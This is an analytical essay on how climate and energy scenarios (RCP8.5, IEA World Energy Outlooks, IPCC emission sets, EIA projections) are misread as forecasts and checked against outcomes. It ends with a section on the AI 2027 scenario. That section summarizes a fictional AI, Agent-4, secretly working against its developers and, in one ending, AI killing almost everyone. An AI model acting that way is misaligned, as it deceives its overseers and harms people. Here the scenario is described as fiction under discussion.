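The survey didn't define "truth" and had no question about whether respondents expected their scenarios to come true, so the answers from the 59 don't show that they were forecasting. A modeler might well have meant that the calculation correctly follows from its inputs, which is all a scenario developer needs to claim.

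When asked about presentation, most respondents agreed that nobody can read a scenario properly without information about the model, assumptions and data. Yet 55 percent also agreed that model-based analyses should be easy to interpret without knowing any of these. Some of them may just have wanted better writing. But a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, so a result read without those assumptions is no longer a scenario. Many modelers seem to want results that depend on assumptions but can be understood without them.

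Most of the 211 IPCC authors who answered a survey for *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* doubted that the world would keep warming well below 2°C. They were more hopeful that it would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of the century. The IPCC's scenarios don't include these expectations.

### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

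The best-known record of people using a scenario as a forecast concerns RCP8.5, one of four Representative Concentration Pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The 8.5 is its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy the gases trap, in watts per square meter. The IPCC selected the four from hundreds of published scenarios so that climate modelers could start work while other researchers developed the accompanying social and economic stories. The pathways' database included guidance not to interpret the differences between the pathways directly as a result of climate policy.

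According to Pielke and Ritchie, the IPCC ignored this guidance when it labeled RCP8.5 the only "business as usual" pathway of the four. They searched Google Scholar for papers from January 2020 to mid-June 2021 to see how widely researchers used the scenario. Almost 7,200 papers used RCP8.5, roughly 95 a week, and nearly 1,500 used its successor, SSP5-8.5.

The search counted 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5, and a paper can use the pathway as an extreme case without calling it business as usual. The misleading label therefore had many chances to spread, but we can't tell from the total how many papers repeated it.

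Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had made a narrower objection in *Nature* in January 2020. They wrote that the world RCP8.5 describes was becoming less plausible every year. They asked researchers to stop presenting it as the likely outcome, but did not object to studying it as a worst case.

Climate modelers mostly say they never needed RCP8.5 to be likely. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeler, explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that a climate model responds to emissions regardless of the story behind them, and that modelers basically need a low, a middle and a high case. A high case makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation. It also brings enough models to 3 or 4°C of warming for researchers to study such a world. Schmidt adds that simulated Greenland ice sheets melted more slowly than the real one, even when researchers gave the models RCP8.5's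 warming. An exaggerated input may therefore bring the results of a model that reacts too weakly closer to reality.

These are good reasons to run RCP8.5, but they don't justify the label. Other scientists disagreed about the label in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (2021), three letters in Issues in Science and Technology answering Pielke and Ritchie. Chris Field, who directs an environmental institute at Stanford, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that describing RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway without climate policies was "100% accurate", even if the pathway no longer looked likely. A researcher at Columbia University and NASA called the same wording sloppy and wanted it to end. The director of NASA's Goddard Institute and a colleague thought the phrase was poorly defined, particularly for a general audience, and dismissed the counting of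 mentions as "pointless and misleading". A city planner who takes "business as usual" to mean "what will happen if we carry on" is hardly careless when eminent scientists can't agree on what it means.

Field and McNutt also argue that warnings about RCP8.5 helped bring about the policies and technologies that have since made it unlikely. If so, the scenario was both self-defeating and useful. But they offer no evidence that separates its effect from the other pressures on governments to act, so their explanation remains a possibility.

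The IPCC has since dropped the "business as usual" label. In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, it said that neither RCP8.5 nor its successor was a typical business-as-usual projection, according to a quotation in AEI's *the battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*. The IPCC also called high-end scenarios considerably less likely than before, though still possible. It had long declined to say how likely its scenarios were.

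The newest set of scenarios, published in 2026 for the next round of climate modeling, omits RCP8.5. Its High scenario reaches the same forcing about 20 years later. Schmidt calls this a routine update that had been planned for years, and he scorns anyone who presents it as an admission of error. Detlef van Vuuren, the lead author of the new set, told *The Australian* that RCP8.5 had "become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. Pielke quotes this in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* and disputes the explanation. He thinks the pathway was never plausible, since it would have required five times the world's proven coal reserves.

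Proven reserves can grow when prices rise or mining improves, so his coal figure isn't a hard limit, although a factor of five is a lot for such growth to account for. The answer matters for the assumption test because, if van Vuuren is right, governments and engineers changed the world that RCP8.5 described, whereas if Pielke is right, there was little to change.

Reading RCP8.5 as the expected future also distorts estimates of what climate policy has achieved. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares the new medium scenario with two versions of a world without further action. Expected warming by 2100 has fallen by about 1.7°C if measured from RCP8.5, but by only 0.7°C if measured from the average of the IPCC's baseline scenarios, which is about 3.5°C. A government that used the larger figure would credit past policy with preventing an extra 1°C of warming that it may not have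 prevented, and might expect too much from continuing the same policies.

Schmidt concedes that consultants and banks have used climate projections as predictions, and that adaptation planners have often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely. Pielke and Ritchie describe an industry that sells predictive products based on these pathways to governments and companies. They also say that the US government drew on IPCC scenarios for its social cost of carbon, the estimate of damage per ton that it uses to judge regulations. A cost-benefit analysis has to weight possible futures, and an analyst who picks only one gives it all the weight. An official who uses a scenario in such an analysis therefore treats it as an expectation, whatever its authors intended. Neither Schmidt nor Pielke and Ritchie trace a particular bad investment or rule to this misuse, so the evidence that misuse is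 widespread is stronger than the evidence that it has done damage.

(Readers on the other side do it too. Under Schmidt's post, one commenter praises RCP8.5 for correctly projecting when warming would reach 1.5°C, and uses this to taunt another commenter over his own prediction.)

### The 2025 Outlook as a forecast

The IEA's scenarios reach the public through fewer intermediaries than the IPCC's, but their conditions can be dropped just as quickly. Some newspapers reported the Current Policies Scenario of the *World Energy Outlook 2025*, in which oil demand grows until 2050, as the agency's forecast. Carbon Brief instead based its headline on the Stated Policies Scenario, writing that fossil fuel use would peak before 2030 "unless" governments abandoned their stated policies. A reader who saw both stories without the conditions would think the agency had contradicted itself.

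Campaigners for and against fossil fuels both tend to read the IEA's outlooks as forecasts. EPRINC, an American energy policy group, criticizes outlooks from BP and the IEA for assumptions about new technology and electrification that it considers too optimistic. It doubts that the models can accurately project technological progress and policy, and warns officials about the uncertainty of "forecasts". This criticism is reasonable if applied to a forecast, but if applied to a normative scenario, which describes a path to a chosen goal, it shows only that the path would be hard to follow. Advocates of solar power have for years circulated charts in which actual growth exceeds one IEA outlook after another, as proof that the agency can't forecast.

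The Republicans who accused the IEA of discouraging investment by publishing early peaks in demand must also have assumed that investors believe its scenarios. They may be right, given how popular the Outlook was among the Swiss utilities. But advocates have an interest in treating scenarios as forecasts, because forecasts are easier to attack and more impressive to quote. Their statements show how they argue, but are poor evidence of how an investment committee reads the scenarios. Newspaper headlines are also limited evidence, because a fund manager who saw one may then have read the report.

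### Who is responsible for a foreseeable misreading

Developers could have foreseen that people would read scenarios as forecasts, because the IPCC expected it in 2000 and printed a warning under its histogram. The dispute is over who should have prevented it.

The case against the developers is that they name the scenarios, decide how many to publish, and write the summary that most people read. They also benefit when governments and companies trust their numbers. In product liability law, a manufacturer generally has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and a warning may not be enough if a safer design would have been cheap. By that standard, a disclaimer doesn't make up for a label like "business as usual", because the label is shorter, easier to remember and attached to the number itself.

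Developers don't always help the readers who do try to understand their scenarios, either. *Energy Perspectives* ran to 900 pages, with basic figures scattered through its annexes. Several of the Swiss researchers wrote to its developers to ask about assumptions or data sources, but they were turned down. Half of the utility interviewees thought you had to take part in developing a scenario to understand how its results came about. If they are right, most outsiders can't check the assumptions, even when they are told to.

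The developers' best defense is that only users know how they will use a number. The IEA can't tell whether a reader wants to teach a class or build a power plant, or how serious a miss would be. The utility that stress-tested its strategy had the same scenarios as everyone else, and used them in a way that didn't depend on their coming true. It is reasonable to expect professionals who commit large sums to read past the summary. The researcher who used the official study "blindly" knew what the group was doing.

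That researcher had a reason to use the official number, though. If it turns out to be wrong, many others will have made the same mistake, whereas someone who uses a private estimate has to defend it alone. Some of the blame therefore belongs to the reviewers and supervisors who accept an official scenario without asking why it suits the decision.

Journalists are often the only people who change a scenario's wording. Newspaper readers usually see only the article, so if it omits the condition, they are unlikely to learn that the figures had one. Including it takes a few words, and reporters can do so on a deadline. In coverage of the 2026 Outlook, Headwaters Wire kept the condition on the Hormuz figures, which the Associated Press reported as a forecast. The press has some excuse when an agency's director makes his own forecasts at the launch, as Birol did, but his did not include the Hormuz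 figures.

It makes most sense to hold people responsible for the errors they were best placed to prevent. The Associated Press chose the verb "forecasts", and the IEA could have done little about it. A bank that sells clients a projection based on RCP8.5 as their expected future has the staff to know better and earns money from the sale. A planner in a small city who found "business as usual" in a scientific paper had no such staff and made no money from the error, so the fault lies mainly with the scientists who used the label. Funders may also deserve some of the blame. Schmidt thinks that ten years between updates of the climate pathways is far too long, and that yearly updates would be possible if funders made them a priority.

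The developers' share of the blame also grows with time. When a kind of publication is new, an agency can fairly blame readers for misunderstanding it. If readers still make the same mistake after twenty years, repeating the same disclaimer is a weak attempt to correct it.

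## Comparing old scenarios with what happened

When an old scenario doesn't match what happened, a developer who disclaims prediction can usually give a reason, most often that governments adopted different policies. Readers can test that explanation when an agency has published scenarios with both weak and strong policies. Suppose stronger policy leads to more solar power, and real policy fell between the weakest and strongest the agency assumed. Real solar output should then fall between the agency's lowest and highest figures. If it doesn't, the agency got something other than policy wrong.

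### Thirty years of IEA Outlooks

Lopez and colleagues compared the IEA's Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. They judged the outlook scenarios, which are based on current policy, separately from the normative ones. Otherwise, they would have counted the world's failure to cut emissions as an error in the IEA's analysis.

In a column for pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer call the outlook scenarios' projections of primary and final energy demand largely accurate. Demand is fairly easy to project, however, since its actual path was, as Pielke describes it, an almost straight line interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic. Coal power was harder to project. The 2006 to 2008 editions showed massive growth, but by 2010 the IEA had cut its figures substantially.

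The IEA's scenarios were too low on solar throughout. The highest solar capacity that Lopez and colleagues found in any edition is 15.5 terawatts in 2050, in the 2022 version of the net zero scenario. In that scenario, annual solar additions rise until 2040, when they peak at 657 gigawatts. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That is already within 8 percent of the peak the scenario projected for 2040.

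The IEA's first net zero scenario, from 2021, did somewhat better. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* finds that solar deployment had roughly reached the scenario's 2030 rate by 2025. That was five years early, a much smaller miss than those of older editions.

Weaker climate policy than the normative scenarios assumed can explain why nuclear power fell short of them, but it should also have meant less solar power, which instead exceeded the scenarios.

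Lopez and colleagues aren't neutral. Their group at LUT University in Finland models energy systems that run entirely on renewables, and its own work has 63.4 terawatts of solar in 2050, four times the IEA's highest figure. Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook*, a separate review of the editions from 2000 to 2020, also finds that they had too much nuclear and fossil energy and too little renewable energy. Teske was at Greenpeace when he served as an outside expert for the 2010 edition. Still, anyone can check the basic finding on solar against the IEA's tables.

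### The 2010 Outlook under three tests

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* has three scenarios. Current Policies includes only existing measures, while New Policies, the central scenario, adds governments' declared intentions. The 450 Scenario is normative and describes a path meant to keep warming below 2°C.

Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, calculate from IEA statistics that the world's energy supply grew by 1.74 percent a year from 1990 to 2017. The 2010 edition gives total demand in 1990 as 8,779 million tonnes of oil equivalent, so the total for 2017 was about 13,990 million. The IEA puts solar output in 2025 at 2,653 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the International Tin Association, which follows the industry because solar panels use tin.

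The table compares these outcomes with the three scenarios and with simple trends starting in 2008. Where the IEA gave no figure for a year, the number is interpolated between the nearest published years, assuming constant percentage growth. The demand trend continues the average growth from 1990 to 2008, which was 1.9 percent a year. The solar trend uses 42.5 percent, the average for 1983 to 2013 in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

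| | Total demand in 2017 (million tonnes of oil equivalent) | Solar output in 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 14,190 | 185 |
| New Policies | 14,080 | 264 |
| 450 Scenario | 13,640 | 344 |
| Simple trend | 14,510 | 4,940 |
| Actual | 13,990 | 2,653 |

The set passes the coverage test for demand, which is a respectable result because the range was only about 4 percent wide. It fails badly for solar, where real output was nearly eight times the highest scenario. Solar output in 2025 was also more than twice what the 450 Scenario gave for 2035, so the eight extra years the solar scenarios had to diverge from real output don't excuse the failure. New Policies gave a total of 197 gigawatts of installed solar capacity for 2025, and the world installed about three times that much in that year alone.

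Comparing the scenarios with a trend also gives opposite results for demand and solar. New Policies missed demand by 0.7 percent and the trend missed it by 3.7 percent, so the IEA's analysts evidently knew something about demand that the trend didn't show. For solar, the trend was 86 percent too high, while New Policies was too low by a factor of ten.

The solar trend involves some hindsight, because its growth rate is based partly on years after 2010. This makes little difference here, since any growth rate between about 20 and 57 percent a year would have come closer to the real outcome than the New Policies scenario did, if we count a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equally bad.

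But an analyst in 2010 had good reason to expect growth to slow rather than to extend the trend. At 42.5 percent a year, solar output in 2035 would be nearly five times the world's total electricity generation that year in the New Policies scenario. The same trend would put solar at 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied a little over 8 percent of electricity, which is itself only part of energy use. Growth did slow, but much less than the IEA assumed.

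The assumption test is the most favorable to the IEA. Governments adopted new policies after 2010, but not the 450 Scenario's program, so neither Current Policies nor the 450 Scenario was tested. New Policies comes closest to what they did, but the IEA expected even that scenario's central assumption to fail. Nobuo Tanaka, then the agency's executive director, wrote in the foreword that "more commitments and more policies will surely follow". Applied strictly, the test leaves all three scenarios untested, so the agency can't take credit for its demand projections and critics can't blame it for its solar projections.

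That seems too generous, because the three scenarios together allow a test. Coal is a rough guide to how strong climate policy has been. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), coal produced 34 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. That is roughly 11,000 TWh, very close to the 10,931 TWh in New Policies and far above the figure in the 450 Scenario. So overall policy probably fell between the two extremes, as demand did, but solar fell outside them.

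### Whether policy can still explain the gaps

Nuclear power also fell below the 2010 range. Nuclear plants produced about 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, or somewhat under 3,000 TWh, while even the Current Policies scenario had 3,510 TWh by 2020. So governments ignoring a normative scenario doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

But the policy defense still holds here, because nuclear policy moved outside the range the IEA had assumed. In March 2011, a few months after publication, a tsunami wrecked the reactors at Fukushima. Japan shut down its nuclear fleet, and Germany decided to close all its reactors. A scenario that kept the policies of 2010 would necessarily have more nuclear power than one with those closures. The IEA can name and date the decisions, and a critic could check their effect by counting the closed reactors.

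Solar policy may have moved beyond the top of the range in the same way. The IEA's defense in 2010 covered more than a list of laws. Tanaka said at the launch that the long-term future would depend on what governments did and how this affected technology and prices, according to the IEA's *Recent policy moves a start but much stronger action is needed* (2010). On that view, governments subsidized solar panels, the panels became cheap, and people then bought them everywhere. China alone installed 368 of the 605 gigawatts added in 2025, so its policies surely mattered a great deal.

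But energy models are meant to calculate how subsidies affect prices and sales, so only support beyond what the 450 Scenario assumed would count as a failed assumption. The IEA no longer attributes the rise of clean energy to policy alone. Its *World Energy Outlook 2024* says that policies and targets "are not the only forces" behind it, and mentions strong cost drivers.

The IEA's own results also suggest that policy changes are too small to explain the gap between its scenarios and what happened. After the US government removed tax credits for wind and solar, the agency's projection of US renewable capacity in 2035 fell by 30 percent in a single year, according to IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025). This was a drastic reversal in one of the largest markets, but its effect was much smaller than the tenfold gap for solar in the 2010 edition. The IEA's methods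 may understate how much policy matters, but defending the scenarios on that ground would mean admitting a flaw in them.

The evidence about costs is more direct, though it comes from the models used for the IPCC rather than the IEA's. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment with the true cost of building solar and wind power in the United States in 2020. Almost all the scenarios' costs were too high, and only one model had a solar cost below the real one. When the researchers rescaled the scenarios to start from the correct cost, the solar scenarios agreed much better with the researchers' own forecast, and only a quarter were above it.

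These modelers mostly erred by starting from the wrong cost for 2020, not by being too pessimistic about how fast costs would fall afterward. In many cases, they had built the scenarios before 2020 and had to project that year's cost. This problem is easy to fix by updating scenarios more often. The IEA has less of an excuse, because it publishes a new edition every year.

Lopez and colleagues instead attribute the miss to the structure of the IEA's model. They say it includes large batteries run by utilities but not those in homes and electric cars, and that its normative scenarios make too little use of surplus solar power to produce fuels. A model with few ways to use electricity at noon will include fewer solar panels. This limitation could matter a lot in 2050, when solar has a large share. It can't explain much of the miss for 2025, because storage is not the main obstacle when solar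 supplies 8 percent of electricity.

The economist Klaus Mohn argues that the Outlook has a status quo bias in favor of fossil fuels, which could come from professional conservatism or from the interests of the IEA's member countries. The coal figures of 2006 to 2008 fit this argument well, but the 2010 edition fits it less well because its central figure for coal power in 2025 was about right, and an agency can underestimate a new technology without favoring older ones.

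Developers also say that their scenarios helped change policies. The 450 Scenario was meant to encourage governments to act, so it may have helped solar grow. But if governments were persuaded to follow the scenario's path, the outcome should have moved closer to that path, and solar grew far beyond it.

### Emissions inside the IPCC's range

The IPCC's emissions scenarios look better in retrospect. Pedersen and colleagues compared four generations of them with real emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, which grew by about 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2018. Emissions stayed well inside the range of the IPCC's 2000 scenarios, and the study finds no systematic error in either direction at the global level. (Two of its authors had a stake in the answer. Rob Swart edited the 2000 report with Nakicenovic, and van Vuuren has led work on later sets.)

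The result looks less impressive once we separate rich countries from the rest. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, emissions grew more slowly than in any of the main scenarios from 2000. Elsewhere, particularly in China and India, they grew faster than in the scenarios. The two errors largely canceled out in the global total. For example, a scenario with 5 billion tonnes for rich countries and 4 billion for everyone else would get the total right if the real figures were 3 billion and 6 billion, even though it got both groups wrong.

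Some of the regional miss came from factories moving abroad. The only trade the scenarios dealt with explicitly was in energy, and countries count the emissions from what they produce, not what they consume. Emissions per person are 1.3 tonnes higher in the United States and 1.4 tonnes higher in the European Union when counted by consumption. Pedersen and colleagues can't tell how much of the regional miss this explains, but they warn that one can be "right for the wrong reasons".

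Errors in the scenarios' regional emissions figures hardly matter to a climate modeler, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. But a negotiator who used those figures in 2000 to decide what to ask of China would have been badly misled.

The range also becomes very wide. Emissions were about 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 1990. By 2100, they are between 3 and 7 billion in the "global sustainability" scenarios and 30 billion or more in the fossil-fueled ones, so emissions could halve or grow fivefold without leaving the range. The paths don't spread very far apart in the first two decades, so staying inside the range for that long is weak evidence that the IPCC's modelers understood what drives emissions.

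The IPCC's first set, from 1990, had only four scenarios. Emissions rose above all of them after 2000, so the set fails the coverage test. But its highest scenario was close to the real outcome, with emissions growing by 1.7 percent a year from 1985 to 2020, compared with the study's figure of 1.8 percent for the real rate. A later set passes the test even though it was wrong about both halves of the world.

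The result of a comparison also depends on its date, so a study done in 2008 and one done in 2018 could apply the same method and reach different conclusions. In 1998 and 2003, critics complained that the emissions in the IPCC's scenarios were too high. Then emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and other critics worried that the top of the range was too low. Growth slowed to below 1 percent a year from 2013 to 2016, which brought emissions back toward the middle of the range.

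Two studies done in the same year can reach different results if they compare emissions with different scenarios. Le Quéré, Raupach and Canadell explained in 2010 that they had compared recent emissions with the average of each group of scenarios, and that emissions were above all the averages. Other researchers assumed they had used the six scenarios that the IPCC had chosen as illustrations, one of which was higher than real emissions. Some concluded that the IPCC might be underestimating global warming, but Le Quéré and her colleagues said their results did not support this.

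The policy defense is awkward for the IPCC here because it casts doubt on an apparent success. If the climate policies that the 2000 scenarios left out have lowered emissions, then emissions without those policies would have been higher in the range, or perhaps above it. Pedersen and colleagues accept that policy makes such comparisons increasingly problematic. They suggest three possible reasons for the slowdown after 2012: climate policy, cheaper renewables and the spread of fracking, which replaced some coal with gas. The IPCC's reports may have contributed to climate policy, but its emissions scenarios did not lead anyone to start fracking.

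### Error ranges built from past misses

A user can assume that future misses will be about as large as past ones, instead of arguing over the cause of each miss. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) apply this assumption to the *Annual Energy Outlook* of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistics agency. The Outlook contains a central "reference case" and several alternative scenarios, all without probabilities.

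For each quantity, the method uses the reference case's past errors, grouped by whether the projection looked one year ahead, two years ahead and so on. It then puts a bell curve with the same spread around the newest projection. Suppose the errors in the EIA's projections of electricity sales five years ahead have had a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the new projection is 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours. The outcome should then fall between about 3,550 and 4,590 billion 80 percent of the time.

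Kaack and colleagues tested the bell curve on editions from 2003 to 2014, using only errors from before each edition. Their scoring penalized both ranges that missed the outcome and ranges too wide to be useful. The bell curve did significantly better than the EIA's scenarios for nearly all of the 18 quantities. On average, the real value fell between the EIA's lowest and highest scenarios only 14 percent of the time.

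That 14 percent is probably the most useful number in this literature for the critics. A company that planned only for outcomes between the EIA's scenarios would have been unprepared about six times in seven. But the number doesn't prove that the EIA broke a promise, because the agency published the alternative scenarios to show how the reference case responds to a few changed inputs, not to cover what might happen.

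For 10 of the 18 quantities, the EIA's reference case was less accurate than assuming no change from the latest value, although the no-change assumption was partly lucky because several trends flattened in those years. Correcting for the EIA's past bias would not have helped users much, because a reference case that had been too high in the past was not reliably too high later, except for coal production and household energy use. The IEA's record on solar is unusual because its errors kept the same direction for decades.

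Kaack and colleagues treat the EIA's reference case as a forecast, although they acknowledge that it isn't a best estimate because it assumes that current laws stay in place. They don't check whether its assumptions held, so the errors they measure don't distinguish between the effects of a new law, a recession and a mistake in the model. The EIA measures its own past errors from the reference case in the same way.

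Users of projections can reasonably skip the assumption test. A utility that builds an unneeded plant loses the same amount of money whether the EIA's model was bad or Congress passed a law, so it needs to know how far off the projections usually are. Kaack and colleagues recommend that agencies publish the spread of their past errors. An agency could do so and keep its disclaimer, because a statement such as "Our projections five years ahead have typically missed by 10 percent" describes the past.

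The method has limits, and solar shows them well. It relies on future errors resembling past ones, and even the EIA's long record provides only about 30 editions. None of the 18 quantities is solar power. Percentage errors also hide large underestimates. New Policies was too low by a factor of ten for 2025, which is an error of minus 90 percent, while an overestimate by the same factor would be plus 900 percent. A bell curve can't represent both sensibly. (Kaack and colleagues use logarithms for prices, which solves this, and the same would work for solar.)

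### Whether critics pick the misses

The IEA's defenders can object, with some justice, that critics chose solar because the IEA's scenarios got it wrong. In 2008, solar panels produced 12 of the world's 20,183 TWh of electricity, less than 0.1 percent, so hardly anybody in 2010 would have proposed solar output as the main test of a world energy outlook. People might well have proposed total demand, and on that the IEA did better than the trend.

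However, the IEA gave the 2010 edition a special focus on renewable energy and promised on the back cover to show "what role renewables can play in a clean and secure energy future". Someone who bought it for that reason could reasonably expect it to cover solar well. Solar has also become too important to dismiss as a detail, since it met 27 percent of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, more than any other source. And Lopez and colleagues do report the IEA's success with demand, so no one can fairly accuse them of hiding it.

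The objection has much less force against Kaack and colleagues. The 14 percent is an average over 18 quantities, which they took from the EIA's own review of its past projections. These include oil, gas and coal, electricity sales and prices, and energy use in homes and transport, which are what most readers of an energy outlook want to know about.

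## AI 2027: a dated scenario by authors who also forecast

The IEA and the IPCC publish scenarios but decline to forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario whose authors were also forecasting. They published it online in April 2025 as a story about AI development in short dated chapters, with appendices that estimate when the main events would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. The other authors were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

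In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI. China steals its best model in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In October a whistleblower reveals signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against its developers, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

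The story splits into two endings at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in control. In both, AI becomes far better than people at every cognitive task within months of the decision.

### What the authors claimed for it

AI 2027 calls its story a "best guess" and says "our goal is predictive accuracy". It also describes the story as one of many possible futures and admits that the task is impossible. But it aims to make predictions concrete enough for people to check years later who was right. AI 2027 can't use Gould's defense of the IEA, that readers must choose between the scenarios for themselves.

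In return, they can take credit for hits with less inconsistency than Shell can. The introduction to AI 2027 mentions that Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021 and foresaw $100 million training runs and chip export controls, though he got many other things wrong.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), in which the group behind the scenario replies to critics, reports that they also made a $100 bet at even odds that a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028. The bet was favorable by Kokotajlo's forecast, since he thought AI would probably go well beyond coding by about then, but unfavorable by Lifland's, whose median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

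Some parts of the story were closer to predictions than others, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. On the most important points, such as whether AI systems become misaligned (end up with goals their developers didn't intend) and how far governments get involved, the authors wrote what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew to be improbable. Lifland recalled giving Agent-4's particular goals perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, but any other specific goals would have been unlikely too. Human extinction wasn't a firm prediction either. Lifland thinks it less than 50 percent likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and many of the authors put the chance close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

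Choosing the most likely event at every step can also produce an unlikely story. Suppose some drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, but the chance that it never happens from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 0.97<sup>33</sup>, or about 37 percent. The authors tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more such events.

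The scenario comes closest to giving a range in its two endings. Lifland says the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They thought the race ending more likely, and wrote the other by asking what would most probably leave humans in control. That makes the second ending resemble a normative scenario, although they say they don't recommend it. But both endings start from the same events in late 2027, so they convey uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date.

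### The date in the title

Much of the argument over what the authors predicted comes from confusing the mode, which is the single most likely year, with the median, which is the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. The table shows an invented forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

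| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving that year | 8% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 6% | 35% |
| Chance of having arrived by year's end | 8% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 59% | 65% | |

This forecaster's mode for the arrival of AGI is 2027 and the median is 2029. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is an 82 percent chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is later because AGI could arrive only a little before 2027 but could arrive decades after it.

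Some possible delays have nothing to do with AI. An outside writer, Yitzi, wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the decisive acceleration until the next decade. AI Futures Project answered that if each shock has a 30 percent chance, the most likely scenario includes none of them, even though at least one will probably happen. With three independent shocks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, about 66 percent.

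The authors' real medians for AGI appear in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, and the team mostly kept the original timing. Lifland's own median was never 2027, though he says practically everyone on the team saw it as one of the most likely years.

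A story has to use some date, and a defender can reasonably say that any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of the authors' estimates is fair if the authors disclose where it falls. In the invented forecast, 2027 runs from the 8th to the 26th percentile, so it roughly qualifies. This defense is harder to make for Lifland, who by the time of the podcast put the chance of fully automated coding by the end of 2027 at about 20 percent. Automated coding comes before AGI, so his chance of AGI by then must have been lower.

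This defense is weak on disclosure, because the year was in the title and the medians were much harder to find. The story even calls AI's rise during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything, "roughly our median guess". The authors add that it could happen up to five times faster or slower, so they seem to have meant the speed of the change, but a reader could easily think they meant the year.

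Many people evidently took the title as the prediction. When the authors published a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared its later date with the old mode, 2027, and overstated how much the authors had changed their minds. Some also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo. *Inc* ran a headline about an expert who had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but in the scenario this happens in 2030, and in only one ending.

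AI Futures Project blames the newspapers for substantial errors, but concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians "very prominently". It had already added a note to the scenario's introduction in November 2025, saying that the authors don't know when AGI will arrive and that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's name had led people to focus on the date more than the team anticipated. The note was a sensible correction, but it came seven months late, and few of the almost one million people who visited the site in its first few weeks are likely to have gone back to read the note.

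### Whether the appendices made it a forecast

Lifland says the authors more or less made their forecasts first and then wrote the story to match for computing power and for the goals of AI systems, where they listed several hypotheses and used the likeliest. But they worked on the timelines appendix late in the project, although readers will probably assume it came before the story. It influenced the spacing of some milestones and otherwise mainly explained their reasoning.

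Critics found serious problems in that appendix. One of its models used an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, this had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. The model allowed for each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, whether the starting time horizon is an hour or a second.

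Peter Johnson objected that such a model would produce AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". AI Futures Project admitted that its implementation of the accelerating trend was quick and dirty, but defended the trend as a real possibility for current AI and said the authors had relied more on a second model. In a later, longer critique, the pseudonymous writer titotal showed, among other things, that a graph the authors had circulated did not represent a typical run of their model. The authors agreed and later replaced the graph. In July 2025 they announced updates that made the model's median a year and a half later.

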